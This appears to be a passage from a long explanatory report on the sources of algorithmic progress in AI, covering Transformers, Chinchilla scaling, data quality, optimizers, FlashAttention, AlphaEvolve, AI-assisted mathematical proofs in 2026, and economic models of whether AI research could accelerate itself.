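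The other change was *Chinchilla rebalancing*, a new way to divide a compute budget between a bigger network and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute for a bigger network. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the network about 5.4 times as large and use about 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that the developer should instead use about 3.2 times as much of each. The earlier advice had come from small experiments that didn't count some of the network's weights and didn't adjust part of the training schedule for model size.

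The mistake did little harm in small models but made larger ones increasingly unbalanced. Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives a saving of about 1.2-fold for a training run of 10²⁰ calculations, 3.4-fold for 10²² and 18-fold for 10²⁴. The 18-fold figure is doubtful, since Ho and colleagues calculated a saving of only two- to fourfold for the largest models of their time. Both calculations also assume that developers followed the earlier advice, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

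Chinchilla rebalancing is an unusual method because it required no new architecture or optimizer, only better knowledge of how to use existing ones.

Extrapolated to the typical compute of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² calculations, the gains are:

- 352-fold from moving from LSTMs to Transformers
- 3.7-fold from rebalancing
- 2.6-fold from everything else they included

Together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, or roughly 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, Transformers account for 72% of the total, rebalancing for 16%, and the other innovations for 12%. Ho and colleagues' trend implies a total 6.5 times larger. Better data, or many small improvements that nobody tested, could explain the difference.

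This is a bold extrapolation from small networks to training runs with tens of thousands of times more compute. Even with the measured small-scale results held fixed, the total gain would be 485-fold if the difference between the two slopes were 25% smaller, and almost 36,000-fold if it were 25% larger. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and far less time on LSTMs, so LSTMs might have done better with more tuning.

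Ho and colleagues had estimated the Transformer's gain at 7.2-fold, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 46. They assumed the gain was nearly the same for all the models in their data, many of which were small. If the gain grows with scale, that assumption would hide most of it, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

### When more compute looks like better methods

Effective compute is hard to divide cleanly into training compute and algorithmic efficiency when a method's benefit depends on scale. If a method improves efficiency more in larger models, using more compute raises measured efficiency even when nobody discovers a new method.

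*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* illustrates this with a sequence of ever-larger Transformers that all use the same recipe, including a *mixture of experts*, which divides the network into parts and uses only some of them for each fragment. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs. It doesn't grow when the same models are measured against ordinary Transformers, because they are always twice as efficient.

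If compute grew steadily, efficiency measured against an old baseline would show rapid, steady progress in methods even if the stock of methods never changed. If developers then bought compute at a faster rate, measured efficiency would also grow faster, and methods could appear to drive an acceleration that came from compute. The 2.8-fold yearly estimate may include some of this effect, because its data span both LSTMs and Transformers and the compute used in leading models grew throughout.

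Compute alone does not explain the gains either, because developers who had kept using LSTMs would have gained much less from the same chips. The method and the compute were both necessary, and any formula for dividing their joint effect depends on an arbitrary choice of baseline.

Good methods are also harder to find when their benefits depend on scale. A change that looks useless in a small experiment might be valuable at the frontier, and only developers with a lot of compute can find out. The optimizer re-tests showed the opposite risk, with a promising gain that shrank as models grew.

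### How much came from better data

The experiments with LSTMs and Transformers didn't test the effect of training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took seven public model recipes and seven public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on every combination, using up to 10¹⁹ calculations for some of them, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

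Newer data improved efficiency 12-fold over the six years, and newer recipes improved it 3.7-fold. The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion fragments of text, all from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, developers were drawing on the whole web and training separate programs to recognise the text that most improved a model.

Multiplying the separate gains from data and recipes gives about 44-fold, but using the newest version of both produced a gain of only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han describe the two as mostly independent because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But effects that add up in benchmark scores don't necessarily multiply in compute, and the 15-fold figure suggests considerable overlap.

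Larger models may benefit less from careful filtering. A small network has little capacity to spare for useless text, but a large one can absorb more of it, and strict filtering might leave too little text to train on. The experiment also understates how much recipes help by keeping large training runs stable, because small runs rarely break down. Patel and Han think this stability was the main contribution of research on models, because it made large amounts of compute usable.

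Training data seems to have improved through many successive steps, although progress was uneven. The Pile came after the 2019 collection and was more varied, but it did worse in these tests, perhaps because training on ordinary English prose helps more on the benchmarks than training on material such as patents and computer code. Most later collections select from the same archive of web pages, and filtering a fixed supply of text can improve the data only so much. Synthetic data might extend the supply, but the experiment didn't test it.

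### A race made of small improvements

The NanoGPT speedrun is a good example of methods accumulating. Since May 2024, participants have competed to train a language model with 124 million weights to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight chips. Anyone can build on the current record, so each new record inherits most of the earlier improvements.

The right measure of a new record is the percentage cut in training time, so going from ten minutes to nine counts the same as going from two minutes to 1.8. Fifty successive cuts of 5% would make training 13 times as fast.

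The speedrun has had larger steps as well. According to a summary of *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*, the third record introduced a breakthrough, the Muon optimizer. Deep ideas also kept arriving late in the contest, such as Paired Head Attention, a change to the attention mechanism that came with the 58th record.

Records per month can be misleading, because progress in calendar time has been very uneven. A burst of records may mean that more people are taking part, not that each attempt is more productive. The record list also omits failures, so it can't show how many attempts each success required.

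The contest also measures time on particular hardware, so better code for the chips can set a record without reducing the number of calculations. The total gain therefore isn't a measure of algorithmic efficiency in the sense used for frontier models. Changes that help a small model that runs for minutes also might not help at larger scale. The speedrun shows that many small gains can build on one another when researchers share everything and can test ideas cheaply, but frontier developers lack both advantages.

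### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

None of these experiments covers reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as solving mathematics problems with known answers or writing programs that have to pass a set of tests. Developers use this method to train reasoning models, and it probably did more than any other to change the pace of progress after 2024.

A common version works like this:

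1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, writing out its reasoning each time.
2. A program checks the results and gives, for example, 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training algorithm compares each attempt with the average. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so the successful ones score 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below it.
4. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the reasoning in the better attempts more likely and the reasoning in the worse attempts less likely.

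The process then repeats with many other problems. Nobody has to write out the correct reasoning, because the model uses trial and error to find approaches that work. If the model gets more problems right when it breaks them into parts or checks its answers, training makes it do those things more often.

The method needs a capable base model. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has less than a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, compared with 57% for a model that solves it once in ten. If all eight attempts fail, there is no success to reinforce. Epoch AI's newsletter suggests that this kind of training might have achieved little with GPT-2, so the method's value probably depends on scale too.

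Ho and Berg (2025), cited in the same newsletter, estimate that early reasoning models gained about as much on difficult science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from ten times as much compute. At 2.8-fold a year, that is a little over two years of progress. The newsletter also cites gains of 5- to 30-fold for many other individual changes to post-training, but those figures come from rough calculations.

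The tenfold gain from reasoning models requires more compute each time someone uses them, because they write long answers. Epoch AI's caution that several changes arrived together also applies here, so the figure measures their combined effect rather than the effect of one algorithm.

The method also gave developers a new way to use compute, which could speed up progress temporarily. Suppose a developer starts by using 1% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training and raises that amount tenfold every six months. After a year the two are equal, and from then on reinforcement learning can't keep growing so much faster than total compute. A comment in *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that this explains the recent acceleration in METR's data. If the catching up ended soon, it would permanently bring the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

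So far the ECI trend hasn't slowed as this argument might suggest. But OpenAI's base models began to improve again early in 2026, so better pre-training may have made up for shrinking gains from reinforcement learning. The overall trend doesn't show whether this happened or whether reinforcement learning is still working as well as before.

### A few large steps or many small ones

The best evidence points to a few large steps in how developers design and train models, along with many smaller improvements. Transformers, rebalancing and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks each had far larger effects than a typical new component. Ho and colleagues' data fit this pattern, since the rate of progress clearly changed only once, at the start of the year the Transformer appeared.

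Training data is the main exception. The gains from better data seem to have accumulated over several generations of filtering, and in Patel and Han's experiment they were larger than the gains from model recipes. But those recipes all came after the Transformer, so the experiment leaves out the biggest step in architecture.

A smooth trend in efficiency isn't strong evidence against large steps. Ho and colleagues assumed smooth exponential progress in their formula, so it couldn't reveal such steps. A single discovery can also produce gradual progress for years if its advantage grows with compute and developers keep building larger models.

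On this evidence, having more methods doesn't automatically bring faster progress. Much depends on whether they include another one as important as the Transformer, and three such advances in under a decade are too few to tell whether they are becoming more frequent.

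## What mathematics has contributed

Transformers, Chinchilla's rebalancing of model size and training data, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks brought some of the largest gains in AI, and none of them came from a new theorem. This is a little surprising if the stock of methods grows by accumulation, because mathematics ought to be the part that accumulates most reliably, since a theorem stays true while an optimizer is useful only until a better one replaces it.

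Every training run uses mathematics, but its contribution to progress depends on whether researchers derived an improvement before anyone had tried it or explained afterwards why something already worked. There seems to be no good count of how often each happens, so the evidence comes from individual methods.

### Tuning a small model to set up a large one

Before training a network, developers choose settings such as the learning rate. The best values depend on the network's size, and testing many values on a large model costs too much. In one experiment from *Tensor Programs V* (2022), widening a simple image network from 256 to 8,192 units per layer shifted the best learning rate by roughly a factor of ten. The small network's best rate gave very bad results on the large one.

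The cause is that a wider layer adds up more changes. Take a tiny network with n hidden units, where U and V are its two sets of weights:

f(x) = (V₁U₁ + V₂U₂ + … + VₙUₙ) × x

A training step adds a small multiple θ of each U to the matching V. The sum in brackets therefore grows by θ × (U₁² + … + Uₙ²). Each squared term averages about 1 at the start, so the sum grows by about θ × n. The same step moves the output 32 times as far with 8,192 units as with 256.

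Lowering the learning rate for the whole network would control the output, but the numbers that represent each text fragment would hardly change during training. Their updates don't grow with width, so a much lower rate would make them too small. *Maximal update parametrization* (muP) instead gives each type of layer its own rule. With Adam, the optimizer that AdamW is based on, doubling the width halves the learning rate for hidden and output weights but leaves it unchanged for input weights. Every layer then changes at a similar speed whatever the width, and the best settings for a narrow network are close to the best for a wide one.

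Searching for settings on the small model saves computation. For BERT-large, a language model with 350 million weights, the researchers tried 256 combinations of settings on a model with 13 million weights, trained for a tenth as many steps. Each trial used about 1/220 of the computation of a full run, so the whole search took about as much as training BERT-large once. With the settings they found, BERT-large reached a loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned earlier recipe.

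For a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights, the search used 7% as much compute as pre-training. The new model beat the published one of the same size and roughly matched one twice as large. That comparison is less reliable than the 7% figure because the new model used more precise arithmetic than the old one, and when the researchers retrained the old one as a check, they mistakenly gave it a different form of attention.

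Theory clearly came first in this case. *Tensor Programs V* is the fifth paper in a series on the mathematics of very wide networks and, by its own account, the first with a major practical payoff. But the derivation covers only width. The researchers relied on experiments to show that settings also carry over to deeper networks, larger batches and longer training, and one setting, the spread of the initial weights, didn't carry over well to deeper networks. They also couldn't explain why, as networks get wider, the best settings stop changing well before performance stops improving. The method depends on this, because if both stopped at the same width, the large model would hardly be worth training.

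muP relieves the testing bottleneck, but only once. If a trial becomes 100 times cheaper, researchers can run 100 times as many, and after that the number of trials grows no faster than before. It may have a more lasting benefit for re-tests, since bad settings caused so many of the false claims about optimizers.

### How Muon evens out an update

At each training step, the changes to a layer's weights form a matrix, and a few directions often dominate it. If an update has a strength of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, the layer learns 100 times as much along the first. The Muon optimizer keeps the directions but makes their strengths roughly equal, which is called orthogonalizing the update.

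Calculating the exact answer is slow on AI chips, so Muon uses Newton–Schulz iteration, a decades-old procedure that needs only matrix multiplication and addition. It first shrinks the matrix so that no strength exceeds 1. The textbook version then repeatedly replaces each strength s with a new one:

s → 1.5s − 0.5s³

This moves every strength towards 1, but small ones rise slowly. Starting from 0.1, the strength goes to 0.15, 0.22 and 0.33, and it takes seven steps to pass 0.95. Muon uses a more aggressive formula:

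s → 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

This takes a strength of 0.1 to 0.34 and then to 0.99 in two steps. After that, the strength keeps jumping between about 0.7 and 1.1. Keller Jordan and colleagues, who introduced Muon in 2024, found these coefficients by numerical search. They accepted a rough answer because it did no visible harm to training.

In the re-tests, Muon's advantage over a well-tuned AdamW was up to about 1.4-fold, and the results conflict on whether it shrinks in larger models. In *LoopTitan* (2026), every model trained with both optimizers reached a lower loss with Muon. Those runs used only 5 billion text fragments, so they don't resolve the conflict.

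For a model the size of Llama 3, which has 405 billion weights, Muon should add only about 0.5% to the arithmetic of training. But *Dion* (2025) explains that this figure assumes no chip repeats another's work, and the existing software for spreading Muon over many chips can't avoid such repetition. Muon also needed changes to work on large models. According to *MuonAll* (2025), the developers of Moonlight, a model with 16 billion weights, added AdamW's practice of shrinking the weights at each step and carefully adjusted the size of the updates.

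The mathematics behind Muon is old, and researchers found out how to use it through experiments. The NanoGPT speedrun, where Muon set an early record, suited these experiments because each trial took little compute.

### How FlashAttention saves time by doing more arithmetic

Attention compares every text fragment in a passage with every other one, so 1,024 fragments produce a table of about a million scores. A function called softmax then turns each row into weights that add up to 1.

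A chip has a large, slow memory and a small, fast one. On the A100, a widely used Nvidia chip, the fast memory transfers data about ten times as quickly but holds only 192 kilobytes for each of the chip's 108 processors. The standard way to calculate attention writes the whole table to the slow memory, reads it back for the softmax, writes the result and reads it again, so much of the time is spent moving data.

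*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoided this by splitting the work into blocks that fit in the fast memory. This is difficult because softmax divides by a sum over the entire row, which isn't available until the last block. For each row, the method therefore keeps the largest score so far, m, and a running sum of e^(score − m). When a later block contains a larger score, the method rescales the old sum before continuing.

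For example, take a row with scores of 1, 3, 2 and 5, processed two at a time. The first block has a maximum of 3 and a sum of e⁻² + 1, or 1.135. The second has a maximum of 5 and a sum of e⁻³ + 1, or 1.050. Multiplying the first sum by e^(3−5) puts both on the same scale, and adding them gives about 1.20, the same sum as processing all four scores together.

When training needs the table again to adjust the weights, the chip recalculates it, which is faster than fetching it from the slow memory. In a test with a medium-sized GPT-2, this increased the arithmetic from 66.6 to 75.2 billion operations, but it cut the data moved to and from slow memory from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and the running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

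Attention is only part of training, so training as a whole speeds up less. Dao and colleagues trained BERT-large 15% faster than the record at the time, and GPT-2 about three times as fast as two common implementations.

Dao and colleagues proved that their method computes attention exactly and estimated how much data it has to move. They also proved that no exact method can move fundamentally less data for every size of fast memory. Both main techniques, working in blocks and recalculating instead of storing, were already well established. Their contribution was to recognize that data movement was the bottleneck. Earlier researchers had concentrated on reducing arithmetic, often by approximating attention, and many of their methods saved no time.

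FlashAttention provably computes the same function as standard attention, so developers mainly need to check that the code is correct and fast. Most other changes to the Transformer might make the model worse, so developers have to train models to find out.

The usual estimates of progress also barely register the gain from FlashAttention. They measure algorithmic efficiency by counting calculations, and FlashAttention does slightly more of these than the method it replaced. It gets more useful work from the same chips, so the gain looks like extra compute.

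### Whether theory leads or follows

Many researchers regard deep learning as mainly an empirical craft. Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy in a well-known 2017 NeurIPS talk, because so many of its techniques worked without anyone knowing why. When Noam Shazeer introduced the SwiGLU activation function in 2020, he offered no explanation for its success and credited "divine benevolence". The re-tests of Transformer changes also suggest that theory can't predict which changes help, since researchers had to train models with 19 of them to find that perhaps two do.

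*Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) uses a mathematical analysis of a simplified learning problem to predict that error falls faster with additional data under the Muon optimizer than under SGD, a simpler one. The researchers then trained language models with about 100 million weights on up to 10 billion text fragments. As predicted, the reducible part of the loss shrank faster with more data under Muon. If that holds at larger scales, Muon's advantage over SGD keeps growing. But developers rarely consider SGD for training language models, and the experiment didn't test whether Muon keeps its advantage over AdamW, which is what they want to know.

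Other basic questions about Muon were still open two years after it appeared, although developers were already using it for large models. Ordinary gradient descent often trains at the "edge of stability", where its steps are about as large as they can be without overshooting. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) investigates whether this also happens when Muon trains a language model, which no earlier study known to its researchers had checked. It found that Muon preserves one sign of the edge but breaks the usual link between that sign and another.

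Late explanations can still be useful because they may help predict when a method will stop working. In these examples, though, theory has done more to make existing methods predictable at larger sizes than to suggest new ones. muP is the main exception, but the researchers still had to search for good settings on the small model.

### Older algorithms as a comparison

Progress is easier to measure in older areas of computing than in AI. Researchers can often prove how many steps an algorithm needs for a problem of a given size, and when two programs both find the right answer, researchers can compare them by how long they take.

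In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) traced the history of 113 families of algorithms, each of which solves one kind of problem, such as sorting a list. About half had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved enormously, so an average would describe few of the families well. For moderately large problems, between 30% and 43% of the families had gained at least as much from better algorithms as from better hardware.

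Some families of methods stop improving because they have reached a limit. For instance, any method that sorts n items by comparing pairs needs at least on the order of n × log n steps in the worst case, and known methods already achieve this. The lower bound for FlashAttention is a similar result. Mathematics therefore adds to the stock of methods and shows where further searching would be pointless.

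Optimization solvers are a better parallel to AI training because they combine many techniques. These solvers find the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule for a fleet of lorries. Linear problems allow fractional answers, while mixed-integer problems require some answers to be whole numbers, which makes them much harder.

In *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) compared solvers from the start and end of that period. Better algorithms made the solvers about nine times as fast on linear problems and 50 times as fast on mixed-integer ones. Faster computers made them another 20 times as fast, for total speedups of about 180-fold and 1,000-fold. These averages understate the progress, because modern solvers take seconds on many problems that the old ones couldn't solve in any reasonable time.

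The gains on mixed-integer problems are good evidence that methods can accumulate. A modern solver combines several techniques, each of which leaves less work for the others. It simplifies the problem, adds constraints that rule out useless fractional answers, uses rules of thumb to find good solutions early, and chooses carefully which possibilities to explore next.

But a 50-fold gain over two decades is only about 22% a year, far below the 2.8-fold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the language-model estimate compares different models trained on different data. Even so, the solvers show that a field can accumulate methods for a long time while improving at a moderate pace. Koch and colleagues compared only the two ends of the period, so we can't tell from their averages whether the pace rose in between.

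### AlphaEvolve and Gemini's training time

AI systems now look for better algorithms themselves. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to improve computer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection. It works like this:

1. A person describes the problem, supplies a starting program and writes an evaluator, which is code that scores any proposed solution.
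2. AlphaEvolve selects some of the better programs it has so far and asks a language model to change them.
3. The evaluator runs the new programs and scores them.
4. AlphaEvolve keeps the best programs that work correctly, along with enough variety to avoid getting stuck, and repeats the process.

AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into smaller ones. Google DeepMind reports that this made an important piece of Gemini's code 23% faster and cut the model's training time by 1%. The overall saving is smaller because that code probably took up only about 5% of the training time.

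Matching one year of 2.8-fold progress would take about 100 successive savings of 1%. AlphaEvolve has found other savings too. Google Cloud credits it with a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources, and The Decoder reports that it made a FlashAttention program up to 32.5% faster in benchmark tests. These are Google's own figures, and they can't simply be multiplied together because they come from different parts of its operations.

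AlphaEvolve can improve code without explaining or proving why the new version is faster, as long as a good evaluator can measure the speed and check the output. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out which goals would lead it to valid solutions.

### What AI systems proved in 2026

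AI made far more dramatic progress in pure mathematics in 2026. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old idea about polynomials, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been stalled for at least a decade. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the total computing cost at about $2,000.

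Each of OpenAI's results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step. Lean has made it practical to verify AI-written proofs that are too long or unfamiliar for people to check quickly. It can also confirm old results. In September, Anthropic announced that Claude had produced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in 1995, so Claude was translating existing mathematics into Lean.

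The most famous result is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of those zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. In August, an unreleased Claude model raised a lower bound in a related question from 41.6% to 67.2%. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Anthropic did not expect those techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis that he had developed with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean.

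A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Several separately written programs also checked the logic, including two that have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the verified code also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions.

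Human understanding is well behind the software. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was excited by the result but noted no human yet fully understands it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a note in which Alpöge admits he had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, hadn't decided by early December whether to award the prize. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Zvi reports, which may make it easier to study.

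On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each claimed to have proved VP ≠ VNP, another major conjecture, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic、OpenAI 各自宣称证明代数复杂度猜想 VP≠VNP*. The conjecture concerns two quantities that look almost the same. For a two-by-two matrix, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Mathematicians know efficient ways to calculate the determinant of a large matrix, but in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that there is no efficient way to calculate the permanent using only additions and multiplications.

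Anthropic's proof has passed Lean and a second checker, but it is less well established than the Riemann proof. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's documentation as saying that no human mathematician has checked it. Lean can confirm that a proof supports the statement in the code, but not that this statement means what the accompanying paper claims, so a person still has to compare the two. Experts had vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis beforehand.

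Mathematicians are starting to work together on this problem. Lean FRO, which develops Lean, runs a registry called Palomar. For each verified result, it records the exact statement proved, the libraries the proof depends on and reviewers' comments.

### Whether the new proofs have improved machine learning

No one has reported that any of these 2026 results improved a machine learning method. Their subjects make a direct benefit unlikely. Training a language model doesn't depend on how the prime numbers are distributed. If the proof of VP ≠ VNP holds up, it shows that a certain kind of fast calculation is impossible, so it doesn't supply a new method.

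The two largest results date from late November, so there has been little time to find uses for them, and an AI company that found one might keep it secret. The closest thing to a practical tool is probably Hex, a family of algebra libraries for which AI agents write both the code and proofs that it is correct. Lean FRO describes Hex as already competitive with the best unverified software. That would be a gain in computer algebra, but Hex has no reported use in training AI.

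The proofs are better evidence of what AI systems can do than of what mathematics contributes to AI. A model that can settle old conjectures might also find better training methods, but testing those methods would be a bottleneck that computer-checked proofs largely avoid.

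## Estimating whether new ideas are getting harder to find

AI developers spend more on researchers and experiments every year. This extra spending may have sped up progress, even if each unit of research achieves no more than before. Economists have studied this possibility in other technologies and usually found that each unit of research achieves less over time.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared research effort with the growth it produced across a range of industries, products and firms. They found that effort was rising substantially while research productivity was falling sharply. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip density. Each doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it once did. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports that the productivity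 of semiconductor research fell by about 6.8% a year.

"Harder" here means that the same percentage gain takes more research effort. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on the research, calls that baseline odd. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling added about 32 million times as much density as the first. Research productivity had risen enormously when measured by the density each researcher added. For AI, percentage gains are the better comparison because they match the logarithmic scale used to judge acceleration.

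### The burden of knowledge

One explanation for falling productivity is the *burden of knowledge*. Researchers have to learn the existing work in a field before they can add to it, and that takes longer as the field grows. A larger stock of methods therefore gives researchers more to combine but also more to learn. If the burden is growing, we would expect researchers to make their first contributions later in life, specialise more narrowly, work in larger teams and cite more earlier work.

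*Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, a forum post, examines whether teams and reference lists in AI research have grown. It uses 5,186 papers from 12 long-standing journals and conferences, along with 1,422 arXiv papers with more than 15 citations. The average numbers of co-authors and references both rose between 1983 and 2023, and rose faster in the arXiv papers, which cover roughly the last decade of that period. Earlier research found similar trends in mathematics and economics.

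Academic habits could also explain these trends. A commenter on the post argued that graduate students now have to publish more papers, and that collaborating is one way to do it. The post's author conceded that the original wording was too strong and that the data were only weak evidence for a growing burden, but pointed out that teams of inventors have also grown, which academic norms can't explain. In AI, team size is even harder to interpret, because large experiments need more engineers even if nobody has more to learn.

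### An equation for research progress

Team sizes can't show how fast the difficulty is rising. For that, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use an equation that Jones proposed in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

In AI, A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research input and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra research speeds up progress at a given moment. Doubling research input doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, but raises the growth rate by only 41% if λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work.

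The exponent β measures how past progress affects future progress. If β is positive, each further percentage gain is harder than the last. With a β of 0.5, doubling efficiency cuts the growth rate by 29% unless research input rises. If β is negative, past progress makes the next gain easier. So if efficiency is a fair stand-in for the size of the stock of methods, the claim that a growing stock directly speeds up progress means that β is negative.

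Estimating λ and β separately takes a lot of data, but their ratio is easier to estimate. If efficiency grows at a steady rate, the left side of the equation is constant, so R^λ × A^(−β) must be constant too. Taking logarithms gives:

λ × ln R − β × ln A = constant

The two terms on the left can cancel only if they grow equally fast:

λ × (growth rate of R) = β × (growth rate of A)

Rearranging this gives the returns to research, r:

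r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of R)

If r is 2, research input that grows 1% a year eventually makes efficiency grow 2% a year.

Suppose efficiency triples and research labour grows by 60% every year. The formula uses the logarithms of the yearly growth factors, so r = ln 3 / ln 1.6 = 1.10 / 0.47, or about 2.3. Dividing the percentage increases, 200% by 60%, would wrongly give 3.3.

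This calculation leaves out the compute used for experiments. If compute grows fivefold a year and counts for half of research input, the growth rate of R is the average of ln 1.6 and ln 5, which is 1.04, and r falls to about 1.1. Efficiency growth is the same in both calculations, but the second attributes much of it to compute.

### Steady progress with falling productivity

In the version where labour is the only input, progress is steady, but after labour has grown 60% a year for five years, each tripling takes more than ten times as much research as it did at the start.

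The decline would become visible if research input stopped growing. With a λ of 1, efficiency would improve about 2.5-fold in the first year and only 1.4-fold in the sixth. If research labour instead began to double every year, the yearly gain would eventually rise from threefold to about fivefold, even though β remained positive.

Ideas can therefore get harder to find while r remains high. For Moore's law, r is about 5, because density that doubles every two years has a logarithmic growth rate of about 0.35 a year, while research effort grew at a logarithmic rate of about 0.07 a year. For the US economy as a whole, r is much lower, at about 0.27. Erdil and colleagues calculate this using data from Bloom and colleagues, in which productivity grew 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 while research input grew 5.15% a year.

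### Why the threshold is one

While people do the research, steady growth in research input produces steady growth in efficiency, whether r is above or below 1. If research input grows at a logarithmic rate of 10% a year, efficiency grows 50% a year when r is 5 and 3% a year when r is 0.3.

The threshold matters once AI supplies the research input. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. If AI becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. Replacing R with A in the equation gives:

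growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

As A rises, the growth rate rises if r is above 1 (that is, if λ is greater than β), falls if r is below 1, and stays constant only if r is exactly 1.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives an example in which AI researchers each write one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, and each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many researchers.

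| Papers needed for successive doublings | AI researchers at work | Months per doubling | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.6 |
| 2, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.7 |

Each doubling is harder than the last in all three rows, but progress still accelerates if the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty. In the bottom row, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so efficiency would become infinite after eight months if physical limits didn't stop its growth first.

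Progress could also be fast for a while if r is below 1. In Forethought's example, r is 0.7 and the first doubling of efficiency takes one month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

The threshold of 1 assumes that AI has taken over all research tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the period when some tasks still need people. In this model, better technology makes AI research cheaper and also reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Because the tasks are complements, abundant AI labour on some can't fully make up for a shortage of people on the rest. So it matters how quickly AI takes over the remaining human tasks, as well as how much it costs to run.

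### Estimates from software

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for several kinds of software, partly by dividing growth rates and partly with statistical models that allow for random variation in progress.

| Field | Estimated r | 90% range | r from dividing growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess program | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 | 1.7 |
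| Logic (SAT) solvers | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 | 4.2 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 | 1.5 |

The range for Stockfish is a rough conversion from its standard error of 0.15. The figure for reinforcement learning measures how little training data a program needs to reach a fixed level of performance.

Stockfish has by far the best data. Erdil and colleagues used 255 measurements of its playing strength and converted each gain into the speed-up that would have had the same effect. A gain of 100 rating points, for example, is equivalent to running the program about twice as fast. They measured research input by the number of tests developers ran each day on Fishtest, the main platform for testing changes to the program.

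Dividing Stockfish's growth rates gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the better estimate. The division is reliable only when growth has become steady or λ is fairly large. A development team that never grew would still improve its program for years, and dividing that improvement by zero growth in input would give an infinite r. Stockfish's tests grew only 23% a year and its λ was about 0.4, so much of its progress would have happened without any growth in testing. The value of 2.3 in the AI example comes from the same kind of division, so it could also be too high.

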